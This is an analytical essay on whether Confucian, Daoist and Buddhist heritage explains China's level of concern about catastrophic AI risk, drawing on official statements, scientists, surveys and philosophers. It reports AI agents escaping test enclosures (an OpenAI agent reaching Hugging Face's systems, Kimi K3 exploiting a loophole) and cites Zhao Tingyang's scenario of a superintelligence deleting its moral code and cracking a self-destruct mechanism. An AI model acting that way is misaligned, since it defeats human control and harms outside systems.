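# China's engagement with frontier AI risk as a test of cultural explanations

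## The claim under test and why China matters to it

Countries differ in how much their people and governments worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. A common cultural explanation for the low level of worry in East Asia is that people there inherit from Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism a view of humans as one part of nature among others, so the thought of a machine that rivals humanity frightens them less. Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, gave this as one reason why China had seen less panic about AI than the West. Lily Kuo of the New York Times returned to the idea in September 2026, reporting that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and distinctly Western to many in China. The Straits Times also published her report, as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*.

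Yet Chinese scientists and officials now issue such warnings. Senior scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues since 2023. In 2025 the country's internet regulator wrote that AI might one day leap ahead in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control (quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026). In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

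Evidence for the other side is equally easy to find. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, sees no Chinese political leader or company founder talking that way. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put deepfakes and influence operations first. Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay did not mention human extinction. A day later, the internet regulator published a new edition of the document in which it had previously written about machines competing for control. People arguing for or against the cultural explanation can therefore each quote a Chinese official from the same week. How much the Chinese case can settle depends on what the words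 mean and who is speaking.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk, loss of control

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A little-known Chinese start-up released one, DeepSeek-R1, in early 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2025) place it squarely at the global frontier in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*. In September 2026, however, researchers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that their laboratories trailed American ones by months or more.

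*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether because someone misuses it or because of how the system behaves. The standard example of misuse is a terrorist using a model to design a biological weapon, and Chan thinks the leading Chinese models probably carry this danger, as the American ones do. The term excludes deepfakes, job losses and chatbots that foster dependence, although these are also harms and Chinese officials regulate some of them closely.

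*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts in ways that humans can no longer stop or correct. The real incidents so far are small in scale, but they illustrate how it might begin. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke describes how an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She thinks this incident started the latest round of argument about AI safety. She adds that, according to an American security firm, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its enclosure during a cybersecurity test.

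### What "concern" can mean

"Concern" about AI can mean three things. A person may privately believe that AI could end in catastrophe, a person or an institution may say so publicly, and either may give something up to reduce the danger, for instance by delaying a profitable model. Arguments about China often switch between these meanings.

The cultural explanation is a claim about belief, namely that inherited values affect what people find plausible or frightening. But most of the evidence from China consists of statements. Xi Jinping told a national AI conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. He then objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security, which Mint reads as a jab at American limits on chip exports. His remark about human control may express a real worry or may serve to introduce that objection, and we can't tell which from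 his words alone.

People can also hold beliefs they don't state. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, writes that few people in Chinese policy circles will go against the prevailing ideology, and that the list of sensitive subjects has kept growing under Xi. Silence about AI risk is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of concern in China than it would be in a freer country. It is still some evidence, because Sheehan also found the debate over AI rules unusually open, far more so than debate over anything related to Taiwan.

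Costly action is the hardest of the three to fake, though it may be motivated by a different fear. Sheehan reports that Chinese regulators have made some companies submit more than five separate filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it. This is a real burden on the companies, but the rules behind the filings aim mainly at controlling information. The filings show that the state will burden its AI industry because of something it fears, but not that it fears AI escaping human control.

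An interview from February 2026 shows how the meanings can mix. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, that it was better to slow down a little than to lead human society into irreversible danger. China Daily published an English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng was publicly supporting action that requires sacrifice, but the Chinese state gave up nothing by printing his statement. He also said that the developed countries with the most advanced technology had the greater duty to hold back. That view could well come from a sincere scientist or from a diplomat whose country is behind.

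### What the label "Confucian-heritage" covers

A Confucian-heritage society is one historically shaped by Confucian thought, and the term usually covers China, Taiwan, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Singapore. The label names only one of the traditions these places inherited. Song's argument relies heavily on Daoism, whose stories are full of immortals more powerful than humans, and on the Buddhist teaching that all sentient beings are equal. By her account, Confucian scholars seem to be the *most* alarmed of the Chinese philosophers, because robots that look after the elderly affect the family bonds on which Confucian ethics rests.

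The older traditions are also mixed. Big Think notes that early followers of the schools Song draws on often criticized machines. The contemporary philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Ding translated it under the title *The Bostrom of China?*, which likens Zhao to Nick Bostrom, whose book made the subject widely known in the West.

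Mainland China's cultural inheritance was also interrupted. Reformers in the 1910s blamed Confucius for the country's weakness, and attacking him became official policy under Mao Zedong. Red Guards smashed monuments at the Confucian temple and cemetery in Qufu in 1966, and in 1974 a national campaign denounced Confucius together with Lin Biao, Mao's dead and disgraced deputy. Later leaders reversed this policy. The government named its language institutes abroad after Confucius from 2004, and Xi visited Qufu in 2013 to praise the tradition. The traditional culture that Chinese officials refer to today is therefore partly a revival that the party selected and sponsored.

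The Chinese state that is reviving Confucianism is Marxist-Leninist. Its doctrine treats technology as a productive force that drives history forward, and its censors decide what people may publish. Either could reduce visible worry about AI even if Confucianism had no effect. Taiwan and Japan are useful comparisons because they share much of the Confucian heritage but have no such party-state.

All this makes China an imperfect test case. If Chinese people turned out to be unworried, heritage would be only one of several possible explanations, and a defender of the cultural explanation could reply to evidence of worry by saying that Mao had already damaged the heritage. China should still be included because it is by far the largest society on the list and its developers have come closest to the frontier.

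### Who speaks for whom

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as the product of four layers that influence one another: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, companies and journalists argue, and the ministries that write the rules. How much weight a statement about AI risk carries depends on which layer it comes from.

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the institute's notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), these meetings of Chinese and Western scientists have taken place five times since 2023. The participants can exchange ideas but cannot commit their governments to anything. The heads of state-backed laboratories, such as Huang Tiejun of the Beijing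 Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are somewhat closer to the government because their institutions run on public money. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats both men as intellectual leaders whose comments give clues to where policy may go.

Companies consider customers, investors and the party when they speak publicly. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American firms were debating, while Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-signed a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Singer and Sheehan suggest that successful developers may become more hesitant to depart from the party's unspoken norms on frontier safety as it pays them closer attention.

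Think tanks carry ideas from the scholars to the ministries. The most influential in Sheehan's account is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself abroad as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

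The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led among the regulators. It first controlled online content and later wrote the main rules on algorithms and chatbots. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 works out the technical details of such rules. Under the CAC's guidance, it also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the non-binding document whose second edition contains the passage on machines competing for control. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, has favoured growth. It was the second signatory to the final rules on generative AI, which were issued in July 2023 and were softer than the draft. Signature order is one measure of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy.

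Xi and the Politburo sit above them all. They set what Sheehan in 2023 called the direction of travel and leave most details to others. That direction has included the goal, set in a 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030, and more recently Xi's warning to a Politburo study session about unprecedented risks. An article in the party journal *Qiushi* carries almost as much authority, but jacquesthibs notes that some observers may read the warning published there as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

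China's scientists and its government have not engaged with frontier AI risk at the same pace. Chinese representatives attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but Singer and Sheehan judge that progress on frontier safety over the following year was slow and largely limited to scientific experts. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical specialists and the Chinese side brought mostly diplomats. A scientist's signature is therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks. But culture is supposed to influence people rather than governments, so a scientist who grew up in China and fears AI catastrophe is relevant to the cultural explanation whether or not any official listens.

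### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, which is mostly about accidents, and security, which is mostly about enemies. Sheehan therefore has to keep both meanings when he translates Xi's 2018 instruction that AI must be "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". What Chinese speakers mean by AI *anquan* has also changed. Singer and Sheehan write that the phrase mostly referred to content control before late 2022, and that a growing number of senior academics with government ties began calling for action on catastrophic risks only after that.

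A translator can therefore make two sides seem to agree when they agree on little. In December 2024, Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed commitments on AI *anquan*. (Singer and Sheehan count sixteen companies; others count seventeen.) Scott Singer thought the text showed a surprising consensus with Western developers on guarding against catastrophe. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, thought this consensus was partly imaginary. Its researcher Alex Colville pointed to a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that ten of the signatories had helped to draft. Under these, developers must test a model with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, that cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural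 exchange programmes. Two of them produced only statements about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures, which is a safe answer by the logic of the sample test questions.

Colville shows that the word covers censorship, but he doesn't show that it covers nothing else. He grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and a company may be thinking of both runaway agents and Taiwan when it signs.

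Translation can also hide agreement. An English version that uses "AI security" throughout will sound as if it is about cyber defence or censorship, even where the Chinese describes a system that escapes its operators. The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is more specific, though people also use it of a skidding car. *Qiushi*'s warning uses another ambiguous term, 智能爆发, which can mean "intelligence explosion", the established term for AI improving itself at runaway speed, but which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst". In such cases, it is safer to rely on what a passage describes than on the noun in its title.

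### Timeline, 2015–2026

- **2015:** Sam Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
- **July 2017:** China's State Council sets the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030.
- **October 2023:** Chinese and Western scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting.
- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **December 2024:** Leading Chinese developers sign commitments on AI *anquan*.
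- **Early 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, and CnAISDA launches alongside the Paris AI summit.
- **September 2026:** Version 3.0 of the framework appears, a year after version 2.0.
- **November 2026:** *Qiushi* publishes its warning that AI could threaten human survival.

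## The case that culture keeps concern low

Bing Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and her argument grew out of the centre's workshops. For eighteen months from late 2017, the centre brought AI scientists together with scholars of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to discuss how AI was changing what it means to be human and which values machines should learn. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song 2021) contains nine of the philosophers' essays in English. Her introduction, *Context and Inquiry*, makes much the same case as her essay in the magazine Noema. She does not measure the difference in panic between China and the West that she sets out to explain in either text. The workshops also ended years before a Chinese company released a frontier model, so the philosophers were discussing a more distant prospect than people in China face now.

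### Song's three arguments

Her main argument rests on the view that humanity has a modest place in nature, which she calls non-anthropocentrism. She traces it to the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that became a source for both Confucian and Daoist thought. Its readers pictured a trinity of heaven, earth and man, in which humans flourish only by following the laws of nature.

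This could lower alarm because people fear superintelligence partly as a demotion. Someone who thinks humans are by right the cleverest beings in the world loses status when a machine overtakes them, even if the machine does no harm. Someone raised on stories of immortals wouldn't feel that loss, because they never thought humans held that position. Gai Fei, one of Song's contributors, writing from the standpoint of religious Daoism, suggests that its ranks of celestial beings might one day include "Digital Celestials".

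This is a plausible account of how people feel about rank, but someone who is happy to share the world with a superior mind may still worry about being killed by it. Song also draws a more cautious conclusion from the same premise. She writes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature means guiding it and sometimes suppressing it, as many Chinese philosophers advocate. She adds that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China, which leaves it unclear how much the classical doctrine influences Chinese engineers.

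Song also mentions that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will exceed human intelligence. Liu Fenghe, who draws on Buddhism, holds that only Being can produce consciousness and that a machine's abilities are extensions of human ones. This belief would keep people calm, but only because it treats the human mind as special, which is close to the opposite of non-anthropocentrism. It is also partly a forecast about technology, so better machines could change people's minds whatever their heritage.

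Song's argument about change also begins with the *I Ching*, which treats constant change, not static being, as the ultimate reality. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the book: "There is no situation without a way out." Daoists later taught people to adapt to circumstances, and Buddhists taught that everything we perceive is impermanent. People often fear a new technology because they can't tell where it will lead, but if they regard uncertainty as normal, they find it less frightening and expect to adjust.

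That attitude would help with lost jobs or upended schools. It would help less with catastrophe, because people must survive a catastrophe to adapt to it, and they could not escape a lasting loss of control. The argument is also so general that it implies Chinese people should be calmer than others about epidemics, financial crashes and political unrest, but Song offers no such comparison. The Chinese government's long campaign of "stability maintenance" doesn't suggest that its leaders are at ease with disorder.

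Liu's remaining argument is about self-cultivation. Following the philosopher Thomé Fang, she says all three traditions hold that social good begins with individuals who examine and restrain themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore respond to talk of existential risk by looking at humans, who may be "the crux of the problem", since people who don't reflect on their ethics cannot build a morally sound machine. Liu compares any remedy that leaves human ignorance and egoism in place to drawing water with a bamboo basket. Someone who reasons this way may sound relaxed about AI but be no less worried, because their worry is about people. They call for better character, while a Western engineer might ask for a reliable off switch.

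Song hedges all this with "probably" and "perhaps", and she never says that Chinese thinkers are unworried. She reports deep concern about the loss of autonomy and free will, lives without purpose and tampering with the human genome, as well as Confucian alarm over robots in elder care. She therefore only needs to explain why people with these worries would worry less about catastrophe. At least one of her Confucians, Gan Chunsong, doesn't fit that description. He fears what AI and biotechnology will do to birth and kinship, but in Song's summary he also expresses "concern and horror" at the thought of self-aware machines, which might use their physical and mental superiority to protect their own interests.

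### The same claim about Japan

People who work on AI safety have offered similar explanations for Japan. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, listed reasons why his country tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk from AI. Four are cultural:

- Polytheism and friendly machines in anime lead people to expect AI to be a partner, so they underestimate the risk.
- *Sontaku*, the habit of anticipating what one's superiors want and complying before they ask, discourages dissent.
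- A preference for specific situations makes it hard to hold an abstract discussion about the fate of humanity, though people will readily discuss a particular regulation.
- "Agile governance", which means adjusting rules flexibly as events unfold, often delays measures against distant dangers.

Of Yamakawa's four cultural reasons, only the expectation of partnership is about what people believe. *Sontaku* would keep a worried engineer quiet without making them less worried, and agile governance would slow down even an official who fully agreed with the warnings. He also gives four reasons that owe little or nothing to heritage. People don't realize how fast AI is advancing, they struggle to believe that such an enormous danger is real, most of the discussion is in English, and other countries expect little from Japan. He doesn't rank the eight reasons. If the language barrier and the lack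 of information explain most of the low concern, good translations and briefings would close much of the gap, which would then hardly be a cultural difference.

Commentary on the Japan AI Alignment Conference, a meeting about making AI systems do what people intend, gave two explanations for the low level of worry in Japan. The simple one was that Japan is optimistic about technology. The more elaborate one was that axioms from Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's native religion, lead people to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and have good aims by default. One reader agreed enthusiastically, pointing to Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* comics, many of which are about civil rights for robots and few about robots going rogue. He also recalled a story that in the early days of industrial robotics, Japanese factories would hold a Shinto ceremony to welcome a new robot to the team.

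This idea is more ambitious than Song's. She explains why people might not mind if a machine overtook them, whereas the conference commentary explains why they might expect it and still foresee no harm. Someone who holds that axiom would find a warning about rogue superintelligence confused rather than exaggerated. But the evidence for the idea consists of comics, a factory custom and the impressions of people who follow the field, and the part that rests on Shinto can't explain anything about China.

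### What psychologists have measured

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the psychological research and proposes three frameworks to explain why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners.

Their historical framework begins with animism, the belief that spirits inhabit the natural world, which they think was once widespread in both regions. Over the past 3,000 years, Eastern traditions kept more of it than Western ones. Medieval Christians in the West ranked everything in a "great chain of being" that ran from rocks through plants, animals, humans and angels up to God, and later thinkers put humans at the centre instead. The religious framework covers the psychological effects of these beliefs. People who believe that spirits live in seas and mountains see a robot as one more inhabitant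 of the world, while people who believe that only humans have minds and rights see it as an outsider. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and a capable outsider also threatens their jobs and their sense of being unique.

The exposure framework explains attitudes toward robots by people's experience with them. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a family and helps their son out of trouble, while Hollywood made *The Terminator*, about a robot sent to kill. Asia also has more robots per worker, and people often come to like what is familiar.

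The evidence that Yam and colleagues assembled is mixed, as they acknowledge. Li, Rau and Li (2010) found that Chinese and Korean participants liked and trusted social robots more than Germans did. But Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found a difference in the opposite direction, and Haring and colleagues (2014) found similar levels of fear among Japanese and Europeans. MacDorman and colleagues (2009) reported that both Japanese and American participants preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, the Americans only slightly more. Yam and colleagues write that most of their proposed mechanisms "remained untested".

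Their account also draws little on Confucianism. They derive the Eastern attitude from Shinto and Buddhism, and much of their evidence comes from Japan. They treat Confucianism as an exception, because they expect filial piety to make Asians *reject* robot carers for ageing parents. On this evidence, "Confucian heritage" is a poor label for whatever makes East Asians comfortable with machines.

Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine tested part of the theory by studying attitudes toward chatbots. Their first experiment used 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian and 256 of European descent. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. They then all read the same text exchange, in which one party came away feeling emotionally connected to the other. Half were told the other party was a chatbot and half that it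 was a person.

The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Gap between humans and chatbots | East Asian descent | European descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected enjoyment, friend over chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Expected enjoyment, stranger over chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
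| Approval of the exchange, human over chatbot | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Feeling unnerved, chatbot over human | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Both groups preferred humans on every measure, but the gap was consistently smaller among the East Asian students. Those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot somewhat more than those born there (*d* = 0.25), which would make sense if culture mattered and its influence weakened with distance. The difference in approval is less certain than the others because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included 244 students they had excluded for misremembering who was talking to whom.

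The evidence on what explains these gaps is mixed. The two groups did not differ significantly in animism, the supposed root cause. They did differ in how much they attributed human qualities to non-human things, but this did not significantly account for the difference in expected enjoyment. One question from that scale, about whether the average robot has consciousness, accounted for a small part of the difference, but the researchers chose that question after seeing the data. They then ran a preregistered experiment (with hypotheses recorded in advance) with 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. It again found warmer attitudes in East Asia, and this time the tendency to see technology as humanlike explained the difference. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* adds that exposure to technology did not fully account for the difference,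 and that participants were reacting to hypothetical scenarios, not real chatbots.

So there is decent evidence that East Asians, including Chinese people in China, feel warmer towards chatbots, and some evidence about why.

### From friendly robots to catastrophe

The participants in these experiments judged whether a conversation would be pleasant, and none were asked about catastrophe. People can like using a technology while fearing where it leads; for example, many motorists enjoy driving and think that climate change is a disaster.

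There are still reasons to expect some connection. People who like a technology tend to rate its risks as low, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. Stories may also matter, because events that are easy to picture seem more likely, and anyone who has watched *The Terminator* can easily picture machines turning on humanity. This may be the best psychological argument for the cultural explanation, but it depends on films rather than ancient philosophy, and films spread easily between countries. A book on AI in China, excerpted in Big Think (2025), says that American technoculture still dominates the popular imagination.

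The mechanism that Folk and colleagues identified could also work in the opposite direction. They found that people warm to chatbots when they see technology as humanlike. But a machine with a mind of its own may want things, and most accounts of loss of control treat that as the source of danger. This is what horrifies Gan. Someone who sees a chatbot as sophisticated autocomplete may find it poor company but not fear it at all. Showing that people who like robots are less afraid of catastrophe would therefore require asking the same people about both.

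### Three versions of the claim

It is easier to say what would count against the cultural explanation once its three versions are separated.

The *strong claim* is that inherited values prevent serious concern about AI catastrophe from arising at all. If it were true, nobody steeped in these traditions would be seriously worried. The idea that superintelligence would be good by default comes closest to it, since anyone who took that for granted would see nothing to worry about. Song doesn't make the strong claim, and Gan's own book is evidence against it. Chinese AI scientists who sign joint warnings are slightly weaker counterexamples, because a defender can reply that their training was international.

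The *weak claim* is that inherited values lower or delay concern, but other things can outweigh them. Most of the material falls under this claim, including Song's arguments about human rank and about change, Yamakawa's point about partnership, and the frameworks of Yam and colleagues. The claim rules out equal concern among otherwise similar people in East and West who have the same knowledge of AI, the same incentives and the same freedom to speak, but such people are hard to find. It is the most believable version and also the hardest to disprove, because a national opinion survey could fit it whether concern in China was low or high. High concern could mean that something else had outweighed the culture.

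The *cultural claim about form* is that inherited values shape how people express the concern, not whether they have it. Song's argument about self-cultivation and Yamakawa's remark about abstract discussion are both of this kind. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, shows what a Confucian form might look like. He explains that, for a Confucian, a person becomes good by filling particular roles, such as parent, friend or official. Confucian critics of AI therefore object that a care robot cannot form the relationship that care requires, and that machines are replacing dealings between people. Confucian designers would give a machine a role with duties, whereas Western engineers might program it with general rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A Confucian who worries about losing control of AI might then worry that a machine will abandon its role, though Seok doesn't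 draw that conclusion himself.

If the claim about form is right, Chinese and Western warnings should differ in more than language, but sometimes they don't. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), published on a Fudan University site, compares the concepts of existential problem, ontological risk and catastrophic risk. It then assesses proposed remedies such as "scientist AI" and superalignment, meaning methods for keeping an AI more capable than humans in line with their intentions. Researchers in London or Berkeley would recognize nearly all of these terms. The claim about form also doesn't address *how much* people worry, so it can't explain why China worries less.

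### Alarm from the same books

Zhao Tingyang is the hardest thinker to reconcile with the strong claim because he draws on Chinese tradition to argue for alarm, relying partly on the *I Ching*, which Song uses to explain calm. His chapter in her volume takes from it the idea of *shengsheng*, the continued flourishing of life. In his reading, the ancients made things, from fishing nets to calendars, to secure a future for people, so no invention may put the existence of life at risk. Zhao argues that AI and gene editing turn invention into a gamble, and concludes that people should not develop technology capable of destroying the species or civilization.

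Zhao thinks a machine with self-awareness and free will would threaten humanity. Machines have always surpassed humans at particular tasks, and he sees no threat in a program that beats everyone at the board game Go. He doubts that more computing power alone would produce a self-aware machine, because he thinks a program cannot reflect on its own rules unless scientists give it the means. (Liu thinks a conscious machine is impossible.) If scientists did create one, Zhao argues, teaching it human values would not help, because humans are the most dangerous creatures on earth and disagree about values. He thinks a free superintelligence would have no reason to keep a moral code that served only humans, so it would probably delete the code as if it were a virus.

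Ding summarizes a related essay in which Zhao sets two conditions for safety. Humans and AI must have abundant energy so that they don't compete for it, and any attempt by an AI to modify its own programming must trigger its destruction. In the chapter, Zhao admits that the self-destruct mechanism might fail, since a clever enough system could crack it and people might by then depend on the system to survive. In his view, the only sure method is to ban AI that can reflect on itself. Because companies and states have strong motives to build it anyway, he wants a new world political order, based on the classical idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), with the power to stop them.

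Zhao also uses *Journey to the West*, the classic novel about a Buddhist pilgrimage, to argue against the belief that superintelligence would be good by default. The Monkey King, an indestructible immortal, runs riot in heaven, and the gods still think him dangerous after he is imprisoned under a mountain. He stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood, long after he became powerful. Zhao thinks it would be reckless to create a Monkey King of our own.

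A defender of the weak claim can fairly point out that Zhao is one man, and that his argument relies on Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel as well as on the *I Ching*. He also blames the danger on the modern idea that humans may remake themselves as they please, which he traces to European thought. But a professor of political philosophy told Ding that Zhao was known in China as very influential, and Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* reviews a book on AI that Zhao published in 2022.

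Advice to worry early also appears in older and better-known texts. In the *Zuo Tradition*, an ancient chronicle, a minister advises his victorious duke to think of danger while living in safety, because people who think of it prepare and so avoid disaster. The phrase, *ju an si wei* (居安思危), is still an everyday idiom, and its word for safety is the first character of *anquan*. The *Great Treatise*, a commentary in the *I Ching*, attributes a similar thought to Confucius: the gentleman does not forget danger when he is safe, or ruin when he is thriving. A reader of the *I Ching* can therefore learn both that change is normal and that it may ruin you if you are careless.

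Fear of machines also has ancient precedents. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* describes how tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) provoked worries about destruction beyond human control.

Chinese tradition has just as many precedents for calm. The Daoist book *Liezi* tells of a man from the state of Qi who was so afraid the sky would fall that he could not eat or sleep, and people still use his story to mock groundless fears. Big Think mentions the Mohists, who defended invention against the Confucian ideal of transmitting rather than creating, and Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Neo-Confucian who saw no contradiction between Confucius's teachings and technology. The West also has a mixed record. One nineteenth-century German critic thought that even wishing to capture an image with a camera was blasphemous.

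### Can the tradition predict anything?

A commentator can cite the immortals and the man from Qi if Chinese people turn out to be relaxed about AI, or *ju an si wei* and the Monkey King if they turn out to be alarmed. Because this list of texts would have suited either result, it did not predict the one that occurred. Such lists also warrant caution because, as Big Think points out, talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

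Culture may still have an effect. Two societies can know the same proverbs but repeat them in very different proportions, and Chinese families might tell the story of the man from Qi ten times for every time they repeat the advice to think of danger in times of safety. The explanation would then depend on those proportions, which researchers would have to measure separately from the worry they are meant to explain. Folk and colleagues separated a proposed cause from an attitude in this way, on a small scale, when they asked people whether robots are conscious as well as whether they would enjoy talking to one.

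Yam and colleagues cite a bolder model for such a test, a study by Talhelm and colleagues (2014) that compared regions *within* China. Rice farming required neighbours to cooperate more than wheat farming did, and people from historically rice-growing regions still think more holistically. Everyone in the comparison lived under the same government, so differences between China and the West could not explain the result. A similar study of AI would test the weak claim's prediction that practising Buddhists and Daoists in China, or people who see technology as humanlike, worry less about catastrophe than compatriots with the same education and knowledge of AI.

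## Explanations that do without culture

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), Matt Sheehan said that two years earlier people in China sometimes raised AI safety in private, but it was not part of mainstream policy discussion. By the time of the interview, the country's most prominent computer scientists were publicly warning about loss of control. China's Confucian heritage cannot have changed much in two years, so people who follow its AI policy usually look for other causes. *Structural explanations* attribute the concern to China's position and institutions, above all to how close its developers are to the frontier and which experts its officials listen to. On the *strategic reading*, Chinese safety language serves diplomatic or competitive aims and is weak evidence that anyone is worried.

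### Nearness to the frontier

On this account, people start to worry about dangerous AI when they are building it themselves. A Chinese company trains a powerful model, and the company or an outside tester sees it do something alarming. Officials hear about it and realize that they would be blamed if it happened on a larger scale.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that blame matters because China's internet controls keep American chatbots away from most of its citizens, so its leaders may expect more trouble from a home-grown model than from a foreign one. They think a major incident could quickly turn official attention from promoting innovation back to managing risk.

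Parts of this chain are in place. The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, also behaved alarmingly in August 2026, when it got round its test enclosure. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass such enclosures and attack real systems outside, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But that description also fits what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July, and that news would have reached Beijing even if China had no frontier models.

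The dates are a bigger problem. Chinese scientists were writing about AI catastrophe by 2021, and Xi endorsed the principle that AI must stay under human control in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. According to Sheehan, ChatGPT, an American product, set off the public debate. So nearness to the frontier can't have started the concern, though it may have strengthened it. In April 2025, three months after R1, the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

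Being close to the frontier also gives leaders more to lose by being careful. In the weeks after R1 appeared, Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi, who wanted AI to spread quickly through the economy. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, policy advisers discussing AI often bring up a Party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan also found that university groups had produced much of China's technical safety research, while the leading AI companies, which were building the models, had produced relatively little. If first-hand experience of the hazards were the main cause of concern, one would expect the companies to have produced more safety research than the universities, unless the companies had seen hazards and kept quiet about them.

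### How a few experts built CnAISDA

Singer, Elmgren and Guest write mostly about people rather than models. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to reconstruct how a small group brought concern about catastrophic risk into Chinese policy. Chinese scientists joined an international conversation about the danger, used their prestige at home to give the subject weight, and raised it with officials through their positions as advisers. They eventually obtained an institution to represent the issue.

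Andrew Yao provided the scientific standing. Xi has sent him a public letter of praise, and graduates of his highly selective class at Tsinghua have founded leading AI start-ups. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng Yi has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council.

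They began with non-binding documents. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles that included keeping the technology controllable. In September 2021 Xue's committee issued a list of ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The binding rules China introduced around that time dealt instead with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

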